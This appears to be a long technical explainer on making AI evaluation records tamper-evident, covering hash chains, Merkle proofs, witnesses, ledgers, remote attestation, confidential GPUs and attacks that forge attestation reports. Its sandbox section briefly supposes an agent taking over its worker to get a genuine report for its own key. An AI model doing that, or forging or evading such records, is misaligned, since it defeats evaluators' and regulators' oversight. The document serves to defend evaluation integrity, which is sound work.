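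A timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain date. Bayer and colleagues explain that proving a record did not exist before a certain date requires including something in it that nobody could have predicted earlier. An evaluator may want to prove both. If it timestamps its protocol on Monday, outsiders know the protocol existed by then, but the evaluator may have run the tests on Sunday and written the protocol to suit the results. If the test log also contains an unpredictable number that someone else published on Tuesday, the evaluator must have finished the log on Tuesday or later, though it could still have run the tests privately over the weekend.

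Hash functions and signature keys can also fail over the decades that some records need to last. Bayer and colleagues recommend renewing a timestamp before the old method fails, by using a better method to stamp the document and its old certificate together. They correct the 1991 paper's proposal to renew the certificate alone, because once somebody can find two documents with the same old hash, the certificate fits both. A signature also remains good evidence after its key leaks if the signed record was timestamped before the leak, because only the rightful owner could have made the signature at that time.

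### Merkle trees

Long chains are slow to check. Someone who has the last link of a million-entry chain and wants to verify the third entry must work through nearly the whole chain. Bayer and colleagues reduced the work by arranging the hashes in a tree, a structure that Ralph Merkle had already used for a directory of encryption keys. A Merkle tree for eight records looks like this:

```
                    root
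              /              \
         H1-4                  H5-8
        /    \                /    \
    H1-2      H3-4        H5-6      H7-8
    /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
  H1    H2  H3    H4    H5    H6  H7    H8
```

H1 is the hash of record 1, H1-2 is the hash of H1 and H2 joined, and so on up to the root. Changing any record changes every hash on the path above it, including the root.

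Suppose the evaluator has published the root and an outsider wants to check record 3. The evaluator sends the record with an inclusion proof, which consists of H4, H1-2 and H5-8. The outsider hashes record 3 to get H3, combines H3 with H4 to get H3-4, combines H1-2 with H3-4 to get H1-4, and combines H1-4 with H5-8. If the final hash equals the published root, record 3 is in the third position in the tree and has not changed since the evaluator computed the root. The outsider does not need to see any other record.

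An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so a log with n entries needs about log2 n hashes. For a million entries, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the log adds one hash. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares a hash chain with a tree on a log of 80 million events. To prove that a randomly chosen event was present, the hash chain might need 800 megabytes, while the paper's tree-based prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

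Logs grow, so their roots keep changing, and an outsider who saved last month's root needs to know that the new tree still contains the old records. A consistency proof shows this. Suppose the outsider saved the root when the log had six records. At that time the root was the hash of H1-4 and H5-6. The operator now sends H1-4, H5-6 and H7-8, and the outsider makes two calculations:

- Combining H1-4 with H5-6 should give the old six-record root.
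- Combining H5-6 with H7-8, and then H1-4 with the result, should give the new eight-record root.

If both match, the first six records are the same in both trees. If the operator had altered record 3 in the meantime, H1-4 would have changed, and no single value of H1-4 could produce both roots. An outsider who holds the eight-record root would also notice if the operator removed records from the end, because a later tree with only six records would be shorter.

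Crosby and Wallach's main addition was consistency proofs. Earlier designs mostly assumed that a trusted author had built the tree. Crosby and Wallach assumed that the operator who writes and signs the log may cheat, which fits an evaluator that keeps its own records. Their prototype handled 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, or 10,500 with the signing done elsewhere, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for an evaluator.

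These proofs catch tampering only if somebody checks them. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* notes that a dishonest operator could change a stored record and leave all the hashes as they were, and a reader who didn't check the record's inclusion proof would not notice. The site recommends that outside auditors occasionally recompute the entire tree and compare the result with an old root. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is not tamper-evident at all if the operator knows nobody will check a particular entry.

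### One log, two histories

An operator can pass all of these checks and cheat by keeping two logs. Suppose an evaluator runs eight tests and three go badly. It shows a regulator a tree with all eight and shows the public a tree with only the five good ones. Each tree has its own signed root, and the evaluator can supply valid inclusion and consistency proofs for both. The deception can go unnoticed as long as the regulator and the public never compare roots.

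Hashing alone does not stop an operator from showing different logs to different audiences. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proves that hash chains have a property it calls "non-equivocation", but this means only that two different sequences of records cannot feasibly end in the same hash. An operator can still keep two chains with different final hashes and show each audience one of them.

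The audiences can detect the cheating by comparing their roots. If the regulator's root and the public's root cannot both belong to one growing log, no consistency proof will connect them, and the signatures on both are evidence against the evaluator. Crosby and Wallach therefore require users to pass each new root to auditors immediately, and auditors to share roots with one another. Their scheme needs at least one incorruptible auditor. At least one auditor must check each root, but they don't all have to.

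Readers of a published evaluation are unlikely to go looking for other people's roots. Independent witnesses can do it for them:

1. The operator sends each witness its new root, with a consistency proof from the last root that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof, signs the new root and stores it in place of the old one.
3. Readers reject any root that does not carry enough witness signatures.

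An honest witness that has signed the eight-test root will refuse to sign the five-test root, because the operator cannot show that one tree extends the other. The number of signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose there are n witnesses and readers require k signatures. Two conflicting roots would need 2k signatures, so at least 2k − n witnesses would have to sign both. Honest witnesses never do, so the operator cannot get both roots accepted if fewer than 2k − n witnesses are dishonest. With five witnesses and a threshold of four, two dishonest witnesses are not enough for the operator to succeed. With a threshold of three, one could be enough.

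Witnessing takes few resources, since a witness only has to store one root per log. It also raises few confidentiality problems because witnesses never see the records. But witnesses cannot detect a missing run. An evaluator that never enters the three bad tests in any log has only one history to show, and the witnesses will sign it.

Evaluators could also witness one another's logs. Schneier and Kelsey describe how logging machines can exchange their current links and enter them in each other's logs. If an evaluator later rewrote its log, the new version would conflict with its peers' logs unless they agreed to rewrite theirs too.

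### Public logs and confidential ledgers

Certificate Transparency, the best-known system of public logs built on Merkle trees, records the certificates that browsers use to confirm that they have reached the right website. It is meant to expose certificates issued by mistake or obtained by fraud. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari now refuse most certificates that lack evidence of submission to known logs. Website owners can search those logs for certificates they never requested.

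The log first responds to a submission with a signed promise to add the certificate within a set period. A browser that checks only this promise must rely on someone else to check whether the operator kept it. If an evaluator published a log's promise instead of an inclusion proof, its readers would also have to rely on someone else to check that the record was added.

The analogy with AI evaluations is weaker in who does the checking. Website owners have a strong reason to look for false certificates in their own name. A model's developer has a similar reason to look for false test results about its model, but may be glad if an unflattering one never appears. Regulators or rival developers might look for missing results, but they would need independent evidence that the tests took place.

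Sigstore, a free service for signing software, records signatures on software packages in a public log called Rekor. Nian and colleagues cite Sigstore as evidence that this kind of signing can be practical at scale. An evaluator could log a signed hash of an evaluation record in Rekor without building its own log. The second version of Rekor, released in October 2025, does not timestamp entries itself, so the evaluator would also need a timestamp from a separate service.

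Microsoft's Azure Confidential Ledger runs the log's software inside trusted execution environments (TEEs). A TEE is a processor mode that shields a program from the host's operating system and administrators. This is meant to prevent even the service's administrators from rewriting old entries. The ledger returns a signed receipt for each entry, which the evaluator can keep with the record and give to anyone who wants to check.

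With a TEE ledger, the outsider trusts a processor design and one company's code, whereas a witnessed log would require trust in several organisations. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that sends its audit records to this ledger. It explicitly assumes that the ledger never changes old entries and that its receipts are authentic, and it requires the checker to consult an up-to-date view of the ledger. Half of the paper's eight authors work at Microsoft, and the paper does not test the ledger itself. This dependence is probably acceptable for most evaluators, but if the evaluated model belongs to Microsoft or one of its business partners, a second anchor run by somebody else would be a sensible precaution.

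### Does a signature prove more than an outside anchor?

Placing a hash of one's records in a log or ledger that someone else runs is called anchoring. It does not appear in the best-developed scale for the integrity of AI agents' records, which Nian and colleagues set out in *Auditable Agents*. They found that only two of the approaches they surveyed protected records cryptographically or made tampering evident, and they proposed four levels:

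- **Level 0, none.** People can change entries without detection.
- **Level 1, append-only.** Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes connect them.
- **Level 2, hash-chained.** Changing an entry invalidates the links after it.
- **Level 3, signed.** The entries, or batches of them, carry digital signatures, so third parties can check them without relying on the original system.

The order looks natural, and it works reasonably well if the suspect is an intruder. It works less well if the suspect is the evaluator. The difference shows up when each of them tries to change the score from 41 to 47 by rewriting the whole file:

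| Protection | An intruder without the signing key | The evaluator, who has the key |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | succeeds | succeeds |
| Level 1 | fails, if the intruder cannot switch off the enforcement | fails only if somebody else enforces it |
| Level 2 | succeeds, by recomputing the chain | succeeds, by recomputing the chain |
| Level 3 | an outsider detects it | succeeds, by recomputing and signing again |
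| Level 2 with the last link anchored elsewhere | an outsider detects it | an outsider detects it |

If the evaluator is the one suspected of changing the log, an unsigned chain with an outside anchor proves more than a signed chain without one. The evaluator's signature mainly shows that the evaluator stands behind this version of the record. The evaluator cannot later disown that version, but the signature does not rule out other versions. An outside anchor shows that this version existed by a certain date, but may not show who produced it. An outsider needs both the signature and the anchor, and would do best to ask about each separately instead of looking for a single level of assurance.

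The lower levels are also in the wrong order for some purposes. Level 1 ranks below Level 2, but a compliance-mode lock on a cloud provider's servers stops the evaluator from making a change that a hash chain in the evaluator's own files would not reveal. Level 1's definition also covers deletion, while Level 2's mentions only modification.

Nian and colleagues are writing about agents that businesses use, where the operator often wants to find out what its own agent did and has little reason to deceive itself. Their example of Level 3 is Aegis, their own tool, which checks an agent's actions before they take effect and keeps signed, hash-chained records. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each action, including the check, so reaching Level 3 seems to add little delay. An evaluator that already had such a chain could anchor it by sending the latest link to a public log at regular intervals,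 which would take little extra work.

### Log or lock

An outsider can use a log to detect that scores.json was replaced, but not to recover the original. If the file disappears, the evaluator may blame a disk failure, which outsiders will find hard to disprove. Schneier and Kelsey accept that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion and that preventing it requires write-once discs or a paper printout. Crosby and Wallach also consider it impractical to stop a malicious operator from destroying records it holds, so they rely on copies kept elsewhere.

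A write-once lock preserves a file but gives outsiders little proof that it is unchanged. In the slides for their paper, Crosby and Wallach say that the security of "write only" appliances depends on the appliances working correctly. They want the logger to prove that it has behaved correctly. For evaluation records, it makes sense to use both methods by locking each file and recording its hash in a log that someone else runs.

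Crosby and Wallach's trees let an evaluator delete records from a log when rules require it, as they might for transcripts with personal data. The operator labels entries with attributes, such as an expiry date, and the tree's hashes cover both the labels and the entries. When the operator later deletes old entries under an agreed rule, it can prove to an auditor that it removed nothing else.

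## How does a sandbox worker prove what software it runs?

Locks and logs protect a record once the evaluator has saved it, but they don't show which software produced it. An evaluator could run a recorder that leaves out embarrassing commands, then lock the transcript and publish its hash, and the record would pass every check described so far.

In remote attestation, the sandbox worker sends a checker a signed report of the software it has loaded, and the checker compares the report with the software the evaluator claims to have used. The worker can't just hash its own files, because tampered software could send the hash of the genuine version. A more trustworthy component that runs earlier has to do the hashing, and the signature has to come from a key the evaluator does not control.

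### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. In *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) description of remote attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give an example in which start-up code in read-only memory (ROM) starts a bootloader, which starts the operating system's kernel. The kernel can then start an application. Each stage hashes the next one before starting it.

These hashes, called measurements, go into a protected register. Software cannot write a value of its choice there. It can only "extend" the register, which joins the new measurement to the old value and hashes the two together:

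new = H(old || measurement)

The register resets only when the machine restarts, so it works like a hash chain that stores only the latest hash. Anyone who has the files can predict the register's final value. The firmware company 3mdeb (2020) published a short script that repeats the calculation.

Suppose the ROM code starts three further stages: a bootloader, a kernel, and the worker software, which includes the recorder. The earlier toy hash (multiply by 31, add the new number, keep the last two digits) can stand in for H, with the register starting at 00. Before a second run, somebody changes one file in the kernel so that it hides some commands from the recorder:

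| Stage | Original measurement | Register | Measurement after the change | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Kernel | 58 | 02 | 17 | 61 |
| Worker software | 35 | 97 | 35 | 26 |

The final value is now 26 instead of 97, although the worker software is the same in both runs.

The altered kernel cannot undo this, because the bootloader measured it before it could run. It could still report a false measurement of the worker software, which it measures itself. With the toy hash, this would work, because reporting 06 instead of 35 takes the register from 61 to 97. With a real hash function, nobody knows a feasible way to find such a number. The ROM code's measurement would reveal an altered bootloader in the same way. No earlier stage measures the ROM code, so the checker has to trust the manufacturer's claims about it. Components like this are called roots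 of trust.

A checker can tell from a final value of 26 that something changed, but not what. The firmware therefore also keeps an event log of the components it measured, as TianoCore's *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* (2021) explains. The log needs no protection of its own because a checker can recompute the register from the logged hashes, and if the result matches the signed value, the hashes are genuine. The checker would then find a logged hash of 17 where 58 should be.

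Settings matter as well as programs, since one kernel option can switch off a security feature. The boot loader from systemd, a set of Linux start-up software, measures its configuration file and any kernel options the user has set. Firmware may extend the same register, so identical software can produce different final values on two machine models. In that case the checker has to judge each log entry separately.

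### From challenge to verdict

A full attestation has six steps:

1. The chip's maker installs a secret signing key in the chip, or has the chip generate one, and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The worker boots, and each stage extends the registers.
3. The checker sends the worker a fresh random number, called a nonce.
4. The chip or its trusted firmware signs a report containing the register values, the nonce and any extra data that the worker's software supplied.
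5. The checker follows a chain of certificates from the report's signature to the maker's root certificate, which the checker obtained separately.
6. The checker compares the register values with reference values, the measurements it expects.

Anyone who obtains the key from the first step can forge reports. If a factory generates the key elsewhere and copies it onto the chip, it must keep the key secret throughout. If the chip generates its own key, the private key never has to leave the chip, but the maker must still check that it is certifying the chip's public key and not an attacker's.

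The nonce prevents the evaluator from reusing an old report. Without it, the evaluator could boot the approved software once, save the report, and present it later while running something else. A matching nonce shows that the chip signed the report after the checker chose the number. The measurements may be much older. A worker that booted in March and answers a challenge in June correctly reports what it loaded in March.

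The checker can send a nonce only while the worker is running. Most outsiders read about an evaluation weeks later, when the worker no longer exists, so someone else must supply the unpredictable number during the run. Birkholz and colleagues describe a distributor that regularly sends identifiers to workers and checkers. An evaluator could also use a value it doesn't control, such as the latest root of a public log. Timestamps are less reliable because many trusted execution environments (TEEs) have no clock of their own.

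Expired certificates also make old reports harder to verify. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* requires every certificate in the chain to be valid on the day of checking. The root certificate lasts 30 years, but the certificate for the key that signs the report expires after three hours, according to AWS News' *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2023), a summary of an AWS post. A reader who followed the instructions literally would reject any report from the day before. A sensible remedy is to timestamp each report in an outside log within the three hours, so later readers can check the certificates as of that time.

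### Who does the checking?

*RFC 9334* gives names to the parties in an attestation. Its three main roles are the attester, the verifier and the relying party, and two others supply what the verifier needs:

| Role | Job | In an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | produces the evidence | the sandbox worker |
| Verifier | checks the evidence and issues a result | an auditor, a chip maker's checking service, or an outsider with the technical skill |
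| Relying party | uses the result to make a decision | a regulator or reader deciding whether to believe a score |
| Endorser | vouches for the hardware | the chip maker or cloud company |
| Reference value provider | supplies the expected measurements | the chip maker for firmware; the evaluator or an independent builder for the recorder and scorer |

A model's developer can also be a relying party if it wants a valid report before sending the weights to someone else's worker.

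One organisation can hold several roles. This is harmless when a bank checks its own laptops, but an AI evaluator should not be the only verifier of its own workers. If it publishes only "attestation passed", readers still have to trust the evaluator. It should publish the signed report, the event log and the reference values, so that outsiders can choose their own verifier.

There are two ways to pass the result along. In the "passport" arrangement, the worker gets a signed result from a verifier and shows it to multiple relying parties. This suits a published score with many readers, because they don't need to understand a particular chip's report. In the "background check" arrangement, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier it trusts. This seems better for a regulator, who may not accept the evaluator's choice of verifier. But it reveals more, because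 the evidence lists exact software versions, which an attacker could check for known weaknesses.

### Reference values and reproducible builds

A register value is a string, such as the 96 hexadecimal digits that AWS uses, and a reader can't tell from it what the software does. A match shows only that the worker loaded the same software that was used to compute the reference value. The values would still match if that software omitted every tenth command from the transcript.

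The evaluator therefore needs to publish the source code, so that outsiders can look for such behaviour. Outsiders also need to know that the published source produced the program that ran. They can compile the source and compare hashes, but ordinary build tools often produce different hashes from the same source. The tools may write the current date into the file, pack its contents in an arbitrary order, or download the newest version of a library. An outsider who gets a different hash cannot tell whether the cause is something harmless, such as a date, or a hidden change to the program.

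A reproducible build fixes the inputs and removes these variations, so anyone who starts from the same source gets the same file, bit for bit. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a design for running AI benchmarks inside TEEs, publishes the software image, build scripts and hashes so that anyone can rebuild the test environment. The build tool for AWS's Nitro Enclaves prints the expected register values when it creates an image, so rebuilding the image also produces the reference values.

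A checker can skip this work by trusting a signer. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* describes a register that identifies the certificate used to sign the image. AWS recommends basing access rules on this register and the one for the machine's assigned access role, because those rules still work after the image changes. This is convenient for a company that controls its own software, but it is a weakness for an outsider who doubts the evaluator, because the evaluator could sign a rigged image with the same certificate and the register would not change. The outsider should check the registers that hash the image itself.

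Some evaluators cannot publish everything, for instance because the scorer contains the test answers. They could let an independent inspector read the source, build the image and sign the reference value, or they could keep the secret files out of the image and have the worker hash them when it loads them.

Every update also produces new reference values. A verifier can accept any value from an approved set, but somebody has to maintain that set and remove versions with known faults. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* include a common format for publishing reference values, which was still a draft in 2026.

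### A key made inside the worker

A report identifies the software, but the worker may then produce transcripts for hours, and the chip's attestation key signs reports only. The worker can connect the two with a signing key of its own:

1. After booting, the worker generates a new key pair in its memory.
2. It requests a report and supplies the hash of its public key as extra data.
3. The chip signs the report, which now covers the register values, the nonce and the hash of the key.
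4. The worker signs its transcripts with the private key, which it never sends anywhere and loses when it shuts down.

A Nitro report has optional fields for a public key, a nonce and other data, of up to 1,024 bytes each. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the worker puts a public key in its report. The model's developer checks that the key came from a trusted image, then uses it to encrypt a secret that protects the weights and sends that secret to the worker.

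An outsider who receives a signed transcript can make four checks: the signature matches the public key, the report contains the hash of that key, the report's signature traces back to the chip maker, and the register value of 97 matches the one the outsider computed from the source code. The first check fails if anyone edits the transcript, the second fails if the evaluator signs with a different key, and the fourth fails if the evaluator runs a different recorder, because the register value is then no longer 97.

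This reasoning also depends on what the source code does with the key. The report shows that the measured software supplied this hash, but not that it kept the private key secret. If a developer put the private key in the image, the reports would still look correct, but anyone with a copy of the image could sign transcripts. The recorder should also sign only events that it observed. If it signs any file that the evaluator sends it, its signature is little evidence that the events in the file happened.

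### What the report covers

The attestation report covers the software as it was loaded, plus anything that software measures later. Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) keeps these measurements in separate registers. One register holds the initial measurement, which covers the starting contents, such as the kernel and its options. Software can extend the other registers while it runs.

Much of what matters in an evaluation arrives after loading, including the task files, the scorer's settings and any packages the worker downloads. None of it affects the report unless the measured software hashes it. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the worker hashes the model, the test code and the dataset, then obtains a report that ties these hashes to the result.

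A sandbox worker is also harder to measure because the agent's job is to write and run new code. If the worker measured every program the agent created, nobody could predict the final value, and the reference value would be useless. It makes more sense to measure the task, scorer and settings before starting the agent, and have the recorder capture what the agent does.

Software inside a protected machine can usually request reports, so an agent that took over the machine could get a genuine report naming its own key. To guard against this, the worker can extend the register with a fixed marker just before it starts the agent. With a marker of 11, the toy register goes from 97 to 18. With a real hash function, nobody could feasibly restore the earlier value without restarting the machine. Outsiders should then accept only keys from reports with a register value of 97.

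The marker does not help if the agent can read the recorder's key from memory. Abdollahi and colleagues keep the recorder in a separate protected virtual machine in their sandbox design, Airlock. They caution that attestation does not prove that the measured software remains uncompromised.

### The hardware platforms

The main platforms differ in whom an outsider has to trust:

| Platform | Who measures and signs | Whom or what the outsider must trust | Whose administrators it shuts out |
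|---|---|---|---|
| Machine with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | the boot software measures; the TPM signs | the TPM's maker, the first boot code, and the whole operating system | nobody's, unless the measured software refuses them access |
| TEE virtual machine (AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX, Arm CCA) | the processor and its firmware | the processor's maker, its firmware, and the software inside the virtual machine | the host's |
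| AWS Nitro Enclave | AWS's hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines | AWS, and the software inside the enclave | the customer's, but not AWS's |
| Nvidia GPU attached to a TEE virtual machine | the GPU and the processor, each for itself | Nvidia, the processor's maker, and the software inside the virtual machine | the host's |

A TPM is a small security chip, or an equivalent in firmware or software, that stores the registers and signs them. It relies on other components to take the measurements, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. It also does not protect the machine's memory, so an evaluator could boot the right software, produce a valid report, and then log in as administrator and change the recorder while it runs. Outsiders should therefore look for a measured operating system that has no administrator login.

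On a rented machine, the outsider may learn less than the list of registers suggests. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, AWS's TPM for ordinary virtual machines always keeps constant values in the two registers for the earliest boot code, so that AWS can update that code. The outsider therefore can't use those registers to check the code and has to trust AWS for that part.

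Users of a TEE virtual machine do not have to trust its host, although the host's administrators can still delay the machine or switch it off. Users must still trust everything inside the virtual machine, including its kernel, so a small, purpose-built image is easier to judge than a general-purpose operating system with thousands of packages.

A Nitro Enclave is an isolated virtual machine that an AWS customer starts from one of its ordinary machines. Separate registers hold hashes of the whole image, the kernel, the application, and the parent machine's identity and role. AWS's example code computes the role's value by hashing 48 zero bytes followed by the role's name. If someone starts the enclave in debug mode, AWS sets all the registers to zero, so a verifier has to check the values as well as the signature.

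An enclave is a reasonable choice for an independent evaluator that rents from AWS, because the evaluator's staff cannot change the measured software. Like AWS's storage locks, it offers much less protection if Amazon developed the model under test.

Birkholz and colleagues note that someone with physical possession of a device can attack it in ways that a remote user cannot, so a checker may prefer devices on its own premises. If the machines are in the evaluator's building, the evaluator has that physical access, so an outsider who doubts the evaluator would get more assurance from TEE hardware in an unrelated company's data centre.

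Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on platforms from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This strengthens the evidence for the result but weakens secrecy, because breaking any one of the platforms would expose the model or the test data.

### GPUs in confidential mode

Attesting the worker often doesn't cover the model. In a typical agent evaluation, the worker runs the agent's commands, while the model runs on GPUs elsewhere and sends its replies over a network. Even a flawless report from the worker shows only which recorder saved the replies, not which model produced them. To cover the model, the evaluator also has to attest the machines that run it.

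Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode for this. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host, according to its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The GPU cannot protect a model by itself, because the model's software also runs on the main processor. The host must therefore have AMD's or Intel's trusted execution environment technology, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). Data travels encrypted between the processor and the GPU, and the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

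Nvidia offers a service that checks the GPU's report and the processor's measurements together against reference manifests. An evaluator that uses this service relies on Nvidia as endorser, as verifier and, for the GPU's firmware, as reference value provider. The manifests cover only the platform, so the evaluator still has to supply reference values for its own software and a hash of the model's weights.

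Large models need several GPUs, and support for this has improved. Schnabl and colleagues stated in 2025 that confidential GPUs had no multi-GPU support, which no longer holds:

| Generation | GPUs in one protected virtual machine | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | one, or all eight in a mode called Protected PCIe | unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode |
| Blackwell (HGX B200, B300) | up to eight | encrypted |

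In the Hopper eight-GPU mode, NVIDIA also attests the four switches that connect the GPUs. For container-based deployments, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* says that every GPU on a host must be in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine. An evaluator using containers therefore cannot protect two of a host's eight GPUs and use the other six for ordinary work.

In Nvidia's own benchmark of a 397-billion-parameter model on Blackwell hardware, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, so the slowdown is unlikely to rule it out.

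A model that needs more than eight GPUs is harder to attest. Nvidia claims that its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 processors, extends the protection across the whole rack. But the abstract of a talk about Nvidia's attestation at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) still describes it as a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system.

The term "confidential computing" also covers arrangements with different trusted parties. NVIDIA describes one for AI laboratories that rent whole machines. It protects the laboratory's weights by shutting out the owner of the infrastructure, but the laboratory's own host software and administrators remain trusted. It therefore gives little assurance to an outsider who wants to know whether those administrators altered a test.

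### When a service vouches for its workers

Many evaluators run workers in ordinary containers without this hardware. A cloud or build service can still sign statements about these workers. This is called platform attestation.

SPIFFE is a standard for giving programs identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. A SPIRE server first establishes which machine it is dealing with, for example by checking an identity document the cloud company signed. A helper program on that machine then looks up properties of the process requesting an identity, such as its user account or container image. If these properties match a rule the operator has entered, the process receives a short-lived certificate. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, call this approach the most mature authentication option they surveyed. They also point out that it authenticates the container but not the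 content, and does not guarantee what the process will do next.

For an outsider, the more serious problem is who controls the system. The helper relies on the machine's operating system to identify the running image, and an administrator can alter that operating system. The evaluator may also run the SPIRE server, write its rules and hold its signing key, and could then issue the recorder's identity to any program. SPIRE is useful within an organisation, for instance to let a log server reject entries from unknown workers. It helps an outsider only if someone independent of the evaluator runs it.

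SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for showing how a piece of software was built. The build service signs a statement, called provenance, that gives the finished file's hash, the source code version and the build service's identity. At Build Level 3, the service must isolate builds from one another and prevent a build's own instructions from accessing the signing key.

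Provenance connects the source code to the image, but it does not show whether a worker ever loaded that image. A hardware attestation report connects the image to the worker. With both, an outsider who trusts the build service could accept its statement without repeating the build, which would help when an evaluator cannot make its builds reproducible.

An evaluator could also run the whole test as a job on another company's build service, with the log as the output file. The service would sign a statement linking the log's hash to a version of the evaluator's code, and the evaluator's staff would have no access to the machine. Unlike a TEE virtual machine, this setup gives an outsider no measurements of the firmware and operating system beneath the job, and no protection against the service's administrators, who could change the machine without affecting the signed statement. That is probably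 acceptable for a routine benchmark if the service has no stake in the result, but less so for a test that could determine whether a developer may release a model.

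## When is a valid attestation misleading?

An outsider can check a report's signature, follow its certificates back to the chip maker, match every register to a reference value, and still be wrong about what happened in the test. Someone may have stolen the key that signed the report. The agent or the host may have taken over the worker after it booted. The approved software may have contained a vulnerability, or the report may describe a different run or a different machine.

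### A leaked signing key

Researchers have found several ways to extract attestation keys from server chips or otherwise forge reports. BadRAM, disclosed in late 2024, broke AMD's protections with $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. The attacks in the table below use an interposer, a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. Many of the details come from SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* and from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that relies on TEEs. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

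| Attack | Platforms affected | Access and cost | Could attestation be forged? | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | physical access; $50 | on Intel, yes, because the attestation keys are exposed | out of scope |
| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | physical access for under 45 minutes; under $1,000 | yes | out of scope |
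| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory; through them, Nvidia's confidential GPUs | physical access for 3 to 15 minutes, depending on the account, and control of the operating system kernel; under $1,000 | yes | out of scope; AMD plans no firmware update |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | brief physical access and control of the server's software; under $200 | on Intel TDX, yes; the effect on AMD is more limited | out of scope |

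"Out of scope" means that the makers never promised protection against this kind of attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position and lists three recent generations of its Xeon server processors as affected. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the processors encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext until the key changes. Battering RAM and TEE.fail both exploit this, and fixing it requires a change to the hardware rather than a software update.

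The TEE.fail researchers forged an Intel attestation report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. They also write on the attack's website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), that extracted keys let an attacker run AI workloads on Nvidia hardware without any TEE protection. With such a key, an evaluator could produce a valid report for software that never ran.

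Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, points out that TEE.fail requires both physical access and a compromised kernel. A thief would find it hard to get both, but the machine's owner has them from the start. An evaluator could buy one server, extract its key, and use it to sign reports for tests that ran on ordinary machines. The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who rents a machine and worries about the cloud company's software, but it offers little reassurance to an outsider who doubts the owner.

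Some attacks on AMD need no physical access. Fabricked, from ETH Zurich, lets whoever controls the host's firmware and hypervisor forge attestation reports, and it worked every time the researchers tried it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD responded with firmware updates. XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) describes another software-only attack that forges AMD reports.

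### Revocation, hosting and location

The chip maker can revoke the certificate of a leaked key, and outsiders can reject reports from firmware with known faults. AMD makes each chip's signing key depend on its firmware version, so that old firmware cannot sign reports as a newer version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way around this on AMD's third-generation EPYC processors, where software alone can extract the root seed behind those keys. The title suggests that a forger with the seed can sign as any version. If so, outsiders would have to reject every report from that chip.

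Revocation also works only if somebody knows that the key has leaked. The Battering RAM attack leaves no trace, according to KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped develop it, and an evaluator that extracts its own key has no reason to disclose the leak. With an outside timestamp, reports signed before a leak can still be trusted, but only if somebody knows when the leak happened.

Hosting the worker in an unrelated company's data centre is a better response, because the evaluator then has no physical control of the machine. The Ritual employee's post describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. Its author thinks an interposer attack there would involve too many people to be kept secret easily. KU Leuven's researchers are less reassured, and name maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible means of access. The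 remaining risk seems acceptable for most evaluations, as long as the host has no stake in the model.

However, an ordinary Intel or AMD report doesn't show where the machine is. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, and the post's author says that anyone could run it in a basement and get an Intel report that looks just like one from Google's cloud. An evaluator could therefore claim to rent from Google and submit reports from its own server, whose key it has extracted. The outsider needs separate evidence of location, and there are several proposals for providing it:

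- **A second signature from the cloud company's hardware.** Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, tie the TEE's report to one from a TPM that the cloud company has certified. A cheat might combine a TEE report from a machine at home with a TPM report from a rented one, so the design compares measurements that appear in both. The researchers built it for Intel TDX on Google Cloud.
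- **A signed statement of ownership.** Intel has published a format in which a hosting company signs that it controls a particular processor. When the Ritual employee wrote, Intel had not yet released the tools, and AMD had announced no equivalent.
- **Human witnesses.** An alliance that is also called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm that a provider controls particular hardware. They have to check each processor, which does not scale well, and the alliance's public registry could not yet be searched.

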